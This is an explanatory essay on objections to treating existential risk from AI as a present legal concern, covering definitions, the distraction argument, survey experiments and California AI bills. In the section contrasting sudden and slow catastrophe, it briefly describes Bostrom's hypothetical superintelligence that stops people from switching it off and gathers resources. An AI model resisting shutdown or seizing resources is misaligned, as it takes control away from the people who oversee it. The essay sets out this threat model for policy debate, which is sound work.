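# Objections to Treating Existential Risk from AI as a Present Legal Concern, and the Replies

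## What is in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some scholars, lawmakers and AI researchers think the law should respond to this possibility now. Critics object that the danger is too speculative to legislate for, that discussing it distracts from harm AI has already caused, or that lawmakers should wait for better evidence. A person can accept any one of these objections and reject the other two.

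### How the argument began

Fear of machines taking control is much older than the legal dispute, and the novelist Samuel Butler wrote about it in 1863. In October 2016, the researcher Kate Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in a comment in *Nature* that worries about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They said there was no agreed way to measure the long-run effects of these systems. One of their examples was software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants.

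That is a documented harm, meaning an injury from AI that has already occurred and that someone can trace to identifiable people or groups. Another of Crawford and Calo's examples fits this definition less well, because they name no patient whom the error injured. A 2015 study found that a model for predicting complications of pneumonia recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care. This is a documented fault, and writers who speak of AI's "present harms" often count such faults along with the injuries.

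The dispute became public in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the development of the most advanced systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists, announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed the statement.

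The lawyers who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto. But the one-sentence statement proposes no law. A "global priority" could mean a treaty, a ban or a bigger research budget, and people who disagree about all of these could sign it in good conscience.

*Nature* answered about a month later with an editorial urging readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued, among other things, that doomsday talk benefits technology companies. Most of the later dispute repeats this exchange in some form, and much of it is misunderstanding, because the two sides use the same words for different things.

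### Existential, catastrophic and tail risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it as any threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Extinction is only one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

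Others prefer a narrower definition. In a 2022 statute now in the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also recommend reading the term primarily as extinction, because most people in the AI debate are arguing about that. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a difficulty for any definition that simply equates existential catastrophe with extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Bostrom's wider definition also suits the legal debate better, because some of the outcomes people fear would leave everyone alive. For example, a worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent would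 be an existential catastrophe under his definition, but not under the one Congress adopted.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large but survivable harm. Statutes usually define it by a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of damage. A tail risk is any unlikely but very severe outcome, so the term specifies likelihood, while "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" do not. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-three chance of ending humanity is worried about an existential risk that is not a tail risk.

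Swoboda and colleagues show how easily writers confuse different terms for risk. When Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on extinction at the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, he treated "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as the same and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" ones. But "long-term" describes when a harm arrives, while "existential" describes how bad it is. An extinction that some researchers expect within a decade is not long-term, so a reader who accepts Gomez's contrast has accepted, without noticing, a forecast that extinction is far off. On the other side, Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. This makes his case seem stronger than it is, because evidence that AI could help someone start a deadly epidemic supports a claim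 about catastrophe but doesn't, without further argument, support one about the end of humanity.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In her example, a one per cent chance of wrong medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000 give an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. So when two people agree that the risk of extinction is "small", one may mean only its probability, while the other means probability multiplied by cost and is therefore also judging how much the danger matters.

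### Sudden disaster and slow collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has also questioned the picture of catastrophe that both camps tend to assume. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. The event is usually attributed to a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every kind of thinking. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather as many resources as it could, because both would help it make more paperclips, as they would help with almost any other goal. Human beings would be in the way, and it could destroy them without any malice.

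Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions build up and interact, each leaving society less able to absorb the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh develops this in a thought experiment set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public argument nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Any of these problems might be manageable alone, but they make one another worse. People who no longer trust what they read are easier to manipulate, and a government that fears unrest extends its surveillance and so loses more trust. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a major problem.

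If she is right, present and future harms are harder to separate. Hinton once told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's ethical failings, because hers were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, some of the harms that concern Gebru may be early stages of the ones that concern Hinton. A law against AI-driven disinformation would then address both.

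The accumulative hypothesis should not be given too much weight, though. Kasirzadeh grants that not every social risk has existential implications, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Wrongly flagging a defendant in Florida is a grave injustice, but it is not a step toward the fall of civilisation. The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that a collapse would be permanent. Bostrom observes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a total collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain why they would not. The hypothesis therefore begins with documented harms, but its last step is as speculative as anything in the paperclip scenario.

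### Three things "speculative" can mean

Critics who call extinction from AI speculative may mean that it is improbable, that nobody can put a justified number on it, or that nothing like it has happened before. A risk can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, an asteroid impact large enough to end humanity this century is extremely improbable, but scientists can estimate the chance from the record of past impacts.

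Lack of precedent is a separate matter, since people can have good evidence about an event that has never occurred. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, cite the engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the space shuttle's boosters. Six months before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, one of them warned in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. No shuttle had yet exploded, but the engineers had data and understood the mechanism, and they were right. Price and Connelly concede that there is no evidence this clear about AI. The engineers knew the system whose failure they predicted, while today's experts are warning about machines that do not yet exist.

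In the sense most useful for law, a risk is speculative when neither past frequencies nor an accepted theory yields a probability for it. Bostrom accepts that much existential risk is speculative in this sense, but denies that it is therefore negligible. He is plainly correct on this narrow point, because an unknown probability is not necessarily low.

The senses of "speculative" can conflict. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI might destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Very unlikely" is itself an estimate, so if "speculative" means that no estimate has a sound basis, hers needs defending as much as Hinton's does. She may have meant only that the arguments are poor and the technology imaginary. That is a respectable position, but establishing it requires going through the arguments. Both sides also lack numbers. Crawford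 and Calo complained in 2016 that nobody could properly measure what deployed systems were doing to people. Those harms differed from extinction in that they had already happened.

### What the law could do

"Treating existential risk as a legal concern" covers measures that differ widely in cost. Paying for research is the cheapest, and it places no obligation on AI companies. The same is true of a similar step Congress took in December 2022, when it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The U.S. Code's examples of such threats range from pandemics and supervolcanoes to intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has since published its first assessment.

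A reporting duty is more demanding, because it requires a developer to tell the authorities what its systems can do, how it tested them, or what has gone wrong. A safety duty requires the developer to take precautions and makes it accountable if it does not. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before it builds or releases a system, so it must show that the system is safe, and any delay affects everyone. The strictest option is a ban, which hundreds of public figures called for in October 2025. They wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Courts can also hold companies liable after an injury or order them to stop an activity before one occurs, and these measures can be mild or severe depending on the case.

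An objection strong enough to rule out a ban on advanced AI systems may not rule out a reporting duty. If extinction from AI is very improbable, a ban would give up real benefits, perhaps including new medicines, for a very small reduction in risk. A reporting duty would take some staff time, so a much smaller danger could justify it. The demand to wait for evidence supports a reporting duty, since reports are one way to get that evidence.

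The distraction argument holds that discussing extinction reduces attention to AI's present harms or action on them. If it succeeds at all, it may count almost as strongly against light measures as against burdensome ones, because a legislature can spend as many months on a modest reporting bill as on a ban.

Objections to laws on existential risk from AI are often narrower than the slogans used against them. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models in 2024, he objected that it could burden the state's companies and that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. Someone certain that AI could cause human extinction could have agreed with both objections.

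### Who holds which position

The signatories of the 2023 statement want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a priority. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, said in the press release that governments must address this risk and present harms, such as misuse and misinformation, at the same time.

Their opponents want the law to concentrate on injuries that AI is already causing. The Oxford scholars Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) warned of "sci-fi dressed up as science", and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked for attention to known problems such as biased outputs and the erosion of privacy. Gebru goes further and regards the extinction story as a diversion, spread by the same people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, also dismissed much of the futuristic speculation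 and asked for full attention to current issues. People who agree on this may still disagree about how strictly the law should regulate Meta.

A third group doubts the danger itself. Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and other AI researchers, writing in The Conversation in June 2023, called AI that surpasses humans at every task even more speculative than AI that matches them. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the remedy for a doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one". He offered this as reassurance, but supporters of a ban want the law to require it.

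Finally, some people refuse to choose between the two dangers. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take both seriously, and Price and Connelly find it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 statement and has written at length about AI's social harms, seems to belong in this group too. Their answer is persuasive about what people can worry about, but we would need separate evidence about how institutions behave to know whether it holds for a legislature with a crowded calendar or a regulator with a fixed budget.

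## The argument that extinction scenarios draw attention from present harms

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, and whether it is true does not depend on whether AI really threatens humanity. In 2023, most people on each side of the argument offered no evidence.

### The critics' case

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* gave two main reasons, summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, to stop talking about existential risk from AI. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race one another to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate a discussion that ought to include others. The editors also feared that the race would produce new AI weapons and make a catastrophic war more likely. They still concluded, as quoted by Price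 and Connelly, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender put the charge more harshly in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They want lawmakers to look at wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that misdirects regulators. In the summer of 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden to curb "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call these commitments toothless and think the phrase hints at the apocalypse.

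Their article depends heavily on the claim that rogue machines are a fantasy. If they are right, any time a regulator spends on the subject is wasted, no matter how much time is left for dealing with wage theft. A reader who thinks the danger is real has much less reason to accept the rest of the argument.

Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI. In a passage that the blog post *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* reproduces, she points out that a self-driving car with faulty pedestrian tracking can kill someone without being superintelligent. She calls existing systems "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real". Their being real does settle the question of probability, but danger also depends on how many people a system could kill, so her conclusion doesn't follow from her premise alone.

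The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) that catastrophe "sells too well", and that a breach of privacy or a biased algorithm seems trivial next to the annihilation of humanity. Their longer article, *AI and the falling sky* (2024), retells a Buddhist story about a hare who hears a fruit fall, concludes that the earth is ending, and starts a stampede that would have carried all the animals into the sea if a lion had not stopped them. They think talk about AI catastrophe also draws attention from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant microbes, and from AI's benefits. For example, researchers used AI to find halicin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria that older drugs could not.

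### Attention, company interests and justice

These critics are making several claims at once, and the claims need different evidence.

In the attention version of the argument, people and institutions have limited attention, so time spent on extinction is time not spent on bias or fraud. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and his co-authors describe a mechanism in which people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public can settle on a single subject. But even if attention is limited, the time given to extinction may come from subjects other than present harms. A newspaper that runs a story about rogue AI may drop one about football, and readers drawn in by the rogue AI story may go on to read about facial recognition.

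The remedies may overlap as well. Brauner and Chan worry about extinction and argue that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent it. Richards and his co-authors think the worry is misplaced, but they also expect work on present concerns, such as military misuse of AI, to reduce the longer-term dangers.

One version of the argument holds that AI companies profit from fear of their technology. An essay in The Wire Science calls doomsaying "great marketing", because a technology that could end the world must be powerful enough to be worth buying, and a government that believes this won't want China to get it first. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender repeated the charge, telling the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Whether a given claim is unsubstantiated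 has to be settled case by case, because it depends on what the system in question can do.

Critics also disagree about what companies hope to gain from fear of extinction. *Nature*'s editors thought the fear weakened regulation. An article in The Conversation describes nearly the opposite strategy, in which large companies welcome regulation because it keeps out small competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that the government license developers it trusts, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI remarked that licences are "a kinda moat". Different companies might pursue different strategies, but if a critic treats calls for licences and calls for self-regulation as equally good proof that companies benefit from fear, no company's behaviour could refute the theory.

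Finally, the justice version concerns who decides which suffering counts. Its supporters say that a narrow and privileged group has put its own fears ahead of the people AI already harms, many of them in poorer countries. This could be true even if total attention to present harms never fell.

### A reconstruction in premises

Swoboda and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, turned the popular argument into premises so that they could check each one. In their preprint it runs as follows:

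1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

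The conclusion of this argument is that talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from present harms. One way to test it is to ask, for each alleged effect, whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Jecker and colleagues note that Elon Musk gave the Institute $10 million for research on existential risk from AI. The Institute's campaign would suffer if the distraction argument were sound. This is a reason to check how much evidence supports each of the paper's verdicts, though not a reason to dismiss the paper.

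Swoboda and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, which reports that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had nearly octupled since 2022 to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money and the boom then made people worry. More investment also need not distract from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them. ChatGPT probably explains most of the boom, but that doesn't rule out a smaller effect of the sort the marketing theory predicts, in which alarm helps persuade a customer or minister who was already interested.

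Executives are prominent, but academics, politicians and philanthropists with no such financial interest also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think executives owe their prominence to the wealth and power they already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down risks, so an industry does not need to warn of catastrophe to be heard. It is also unclear what AI companies gain by advertising a danger that other industries would have hidden. They may simply believe what they say. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they regard it as ordinary commercial behaviour. They think the prospect of extinction strengthens the case for regulating now.

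Swoboda and colleagues offer thin evidence on how companies frame the debate. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies do care about immediate harms, at least those that damage their brand. They also cite whistleblowers who complained to the American securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about risks, which suggests that the company was trying to limit discussion of every harm. But an apology for something already in the newspapers is poor evidence of what a company's lobbyists discuss in private. Swoboda and colleagues argue more convincingly that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may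 demand more of it.

They observe that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples count against a wholesale shift by legislators towards future dangers, though they are only a small part of the legislative record.

A critic who proved all four effects would still need the second premise. Swoboda and colleagues reject it because a gain in attention or resources for one cause is not always a loss for another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might require developers to remove bigoted material from their training data, but on some accounts of how AI could escape human control, this would do nothing to prevent it. An official who spends a year enforcing that rule has not spent it on preventing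 loss of control. The critics are concerned with the reverse case, in which time spent on extinction risk is not spent on present harms.

The reconstruction makes the critics' argument too easy to refute in one respect. Its first premise combines all four effects, so refuting any one of them makes the premise false. A sensible critic would claim only that some of the effects occur and that one is enough to do damage. The simplest version of the argument, about attention, isn't among the four effects. It comes up only in the discussion of whether attention is zero-sum, where the reply relies on "suggestive" evidence.

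### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide better evidence on the attention version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

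The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. Nobody took part twice. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

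Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. To measure capability, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After Study 1, they realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Study 3 used all three measures.

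The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and 0.00 is rounded. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With so many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they also give an adjusted P.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
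|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
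| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one of those increases remained statistically significant after adjustment.

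The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but that is not a good reason to dismiss the result. Jecker and colleagues would also predict this pattern, in which people still believe that algorithms are biased but find this less important when compared with extinction. The fall did not reappear in Study 3. That study was larger, and each participant rated every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random, as in Study 2, so its estimate is probably more reliable. A rough calculation from the published coefficient and P value gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. This excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it did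 not repeat Study 2 exactly.

Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore stronger than their results. In the text, they accurately report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Participants in Study 3 also considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones, and rated the two about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings are strange if the scale measures how much people would lose, but the scale stops at ten, which may have kept participants from rating extinction as worse.

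The experiment measured what members of the public felt after reading five headlines once. It did not measure how legislators divide their time, how agencies spend their budgets or what lobbyists ask for. It also did not reproduce the competition for space in the news. On a front page, a story about extinction takes the place of another story, whereas the control group in this experiment read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI and, in Study 2, about policies, but they tested the distraction hypothesis only on the three kinds of rating.

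Other surveys also suggest that extinction scenarios hold the public's attention less than critics fear. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Critics could therefore object instead that campaigners who lead with extinction are wasting a chance to build support for AI laws of any kind.

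To show that present harms matter to people, Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists on AI in research. Majorities feared that AI would entrench bias (58 per cent) and make fraud easier (55 per cent). But the poll dates from the year of the extinction statement, and it gives no sign that the publicity had pushed present harms out of the scientists' view.

### Searches, followers and grants

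Swoboda and colleagues also rely on indirect evidence that Grunewald gathered in 2023. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

He found that after the burst of publicity about extinction that spring, Google searches for critics such as Buolamwini, and for most of the organisations that work on present harms, were about as frequent as before or more frequent. He then built a statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. He concedes that his model probably leaves out other causes, and copyright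 is a much wider subject than AI. On Twitter, Bender and other critics gained followers faster during and after the publicity than before it.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so a slower change of priorities would not show up in these figures.

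Grunewald calls each of these strands of evidence weak, and combining them does not remove a flaw they share. Interest in almost everything to do with AI was growing in 2023. The critics claim that concern about present harms would have grown more if nobody had been talking about extinction, and a rising number of followers is compatible with that. At most, Grunewald has shown that the critics' worst fears did not come true that year. Evidence on lobbying would be more useful. If companies brought up extinction in meetings with officials whenever a bill on privacy or discrimination was under discussion, the version of the argument about companies would have real support, whatever the public was searching for.

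Grunewald came to think that the question mattered little, because the disagreement is really about the size of the risks. Critics object to the focus on extinction because they think the danger is unreal or unknowable, not because it lies in the future. If everyone agreed that the danger was minuscule, nobody would want it in a policy debate, and if someone proved a one-in-ten chance that everybody will die within a few decades, nearly everyone would make preventing it a priority.

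He is largely right about the attention version, and Hanna and Bender's article is a good example of what he means. He is less convincing about the other versions. A company can exploit a real danger, as sellers of burglar alarms do. And two people may agree on how large a risk is while one objects that the other decided, without asking, what both should give up to reduce it.

### Whose suffering counts

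In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker says that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a sexist algorithm will refuse them a loan or a racist one deny them parole. She objects partly to who is giving the warnings about extinction. Many prominent warnings come from technology executives and from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2022 description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree, living in North America or Europe. They also report that the philosopher William MacAskill, longtermism's best-known advocate, concedes that his view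 favours moving resources from the global poor to preventing extinction.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, extend the complaint to countries. They argue that what people regard as the "worst case" for AI depends on their culture, including their idea of intelligence. They see a more realistic worst case in which rich countries and their companies write the rules for everyone else. One resulting wrong is what philosophers call hermeneutical injustice, which a group suffers when society's shared ideas, shaped by others, make part of the group's experience hard to understand or express. If "AI risk" comes to mean a rogue machine, a worker underpaid by an AI company may struggle to get anyone to see his low pay as an AI risk.

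Hoes and Gilardi surveyed Americans and Britons about how worried they were, so their results are not an answer to any of this. But the questions that Swoboda and colleagues ask about the other alleged effects apply here too.

There is good evidence that poorer countries have little say. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which the United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third and no African or South American country appeared. It is much harder to show that talk of extinction caused this, because the guidelines dealt with AI ethics in general and came out years before the 2023 statement. Gebru's own example of exploitation does not establish the link either. In her account, reported by Stanford HAI, about 200 subcontracted moderators near Nairobi review violent videos for Meta, some earn as little as $1.50 an hour, and many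 suffer mental trauma. This is a grave wrong, but Meta's leaders were not among those warning of extinction, and the company could underpay people in Kenya without such warnings.

International meetings provide better evidence for the justice version of the argument. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues find this unsurprising, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to national governments. This division of labour is sensible for Britain, which can regulate discrimination at home, but worse for a country whose government has little power over Google or Meta, because an international meeting is one of the few places where it might gain some. Gwagwa and Mollema argue that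 when countries fail to agree on AI rules, those that produce AI benefit most, and marginalised people in the countries that only buy it lose.

Longtermists reply that their critics also leave people out. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that neglecting the future privileges a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority who have yet to be born. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, call for a bioethics that covers several generations. They open with MacAskill's "Future people count" and then quote Émile Torres, who calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

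Jecker and colleagues reply to the longtermists that people who never exist because AI wiped out humanity are not wronged by never having existed. They add that some moral traditions, such as the southern African ethic of ubuntu, allow some partiality towards people alive now.

Both answers may work against Ord, but they do not address the fear that AI will cause extinction within a few decades. Extinction that soon would kill people alive today, including the moderators in Nairobi, so partiality towards the living is a reason to prevent it. Lawmakers would not protect the poor any better by ignoring the subject, since the poor would die with everyone else.

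The justice version does support giving these people a part in deciding how much to spend on each danger. Jecker and colleagues themselves want to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, with particular attention to disadvantaged groups. Gwagwa and Mollema want agreement through the United Nations on which harms and benefits matter most. A legislature could adopt either proposal and still pass a law on extinction risk, provided it heard from more than the companies and their critics in rich countries.

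## Whether laws on catastrophe have displaced laws on present harms

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini warned that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad thinks political leaders use talk of existential risk to divert attention from their failure to deal with AI's current problems. Both claims are about governments, so the survey experiments on the public do not test them.

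### What displacement would look like

If acting on catastrophic risk leads legislators to do less about documented harms, there should be signs of it. A legislature might drop a bill on biased hiring software because its members had spent the session on biological weapons, or pass the bill but postpone its duties. A government might also reassign an agency from studying bias to other work.

A list of statutes cannot show whether laws on catastrophe have displaced laws on present harms. The rising search figures cannot show it either, because interest in AI was growing anyway. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an industry group counted 1,134 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those totals would be much the same if another ten bills had died for lack of time. Timing can also suggest displacement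 where there was none, because a bill on bias may fail in the month that a bill on catastrophe passes only because employers lobbied against it. Laws also differ in force, so one new crime may do more than five reporting duties.

Asking why particular bills failed is more useful. California is a good place to start, because its legislature has considered bills on both catastrophe and present harms every year since 2024, and its governor explains each veto in writing. Governors do not always give their real reasons, but a stated reason is better evidence than two events being close in time.

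### California, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already attempting such harms, including shutting down the electric grid and building a chemical weapon. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

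In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed 18 other AI bills, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists SB 926, which made it a crime to create and distribute realistic sexual images of an identifiable person that cause serious distress. Another law extended the ban on child pornography to images made with AI. A third barred health insurers from letting software override a judgement made on a patient's individual case.

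In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and he contrasted it with bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He did not dismiss the danger of catastrophe, writing that California could not wait for a major one before acting. But when he had to choose that year, he put present harms first, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

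The critics have a better case with AB 2930, which never reached Newsom. The bill would have made companies assess automated decision tools for discrimination, but it died in the Senate at the end of August 2024, after amendments had narrowed it to employment. Opposition from business groups could alone explain its failure, though the bill did compete with SB 1047 for time in the last weeks of the session. Two laws that Newsom did sign, on deceptive election content, were later struck down for reasons unrelated to extinction. A federal judge found that one conflicted with federal law on online platforms and the other with freedom of speech.

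In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. It covers frontier models, which the legislature defined as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) says the law also protects whistleblowers and allows the Attorney General to seek a civil penalty.

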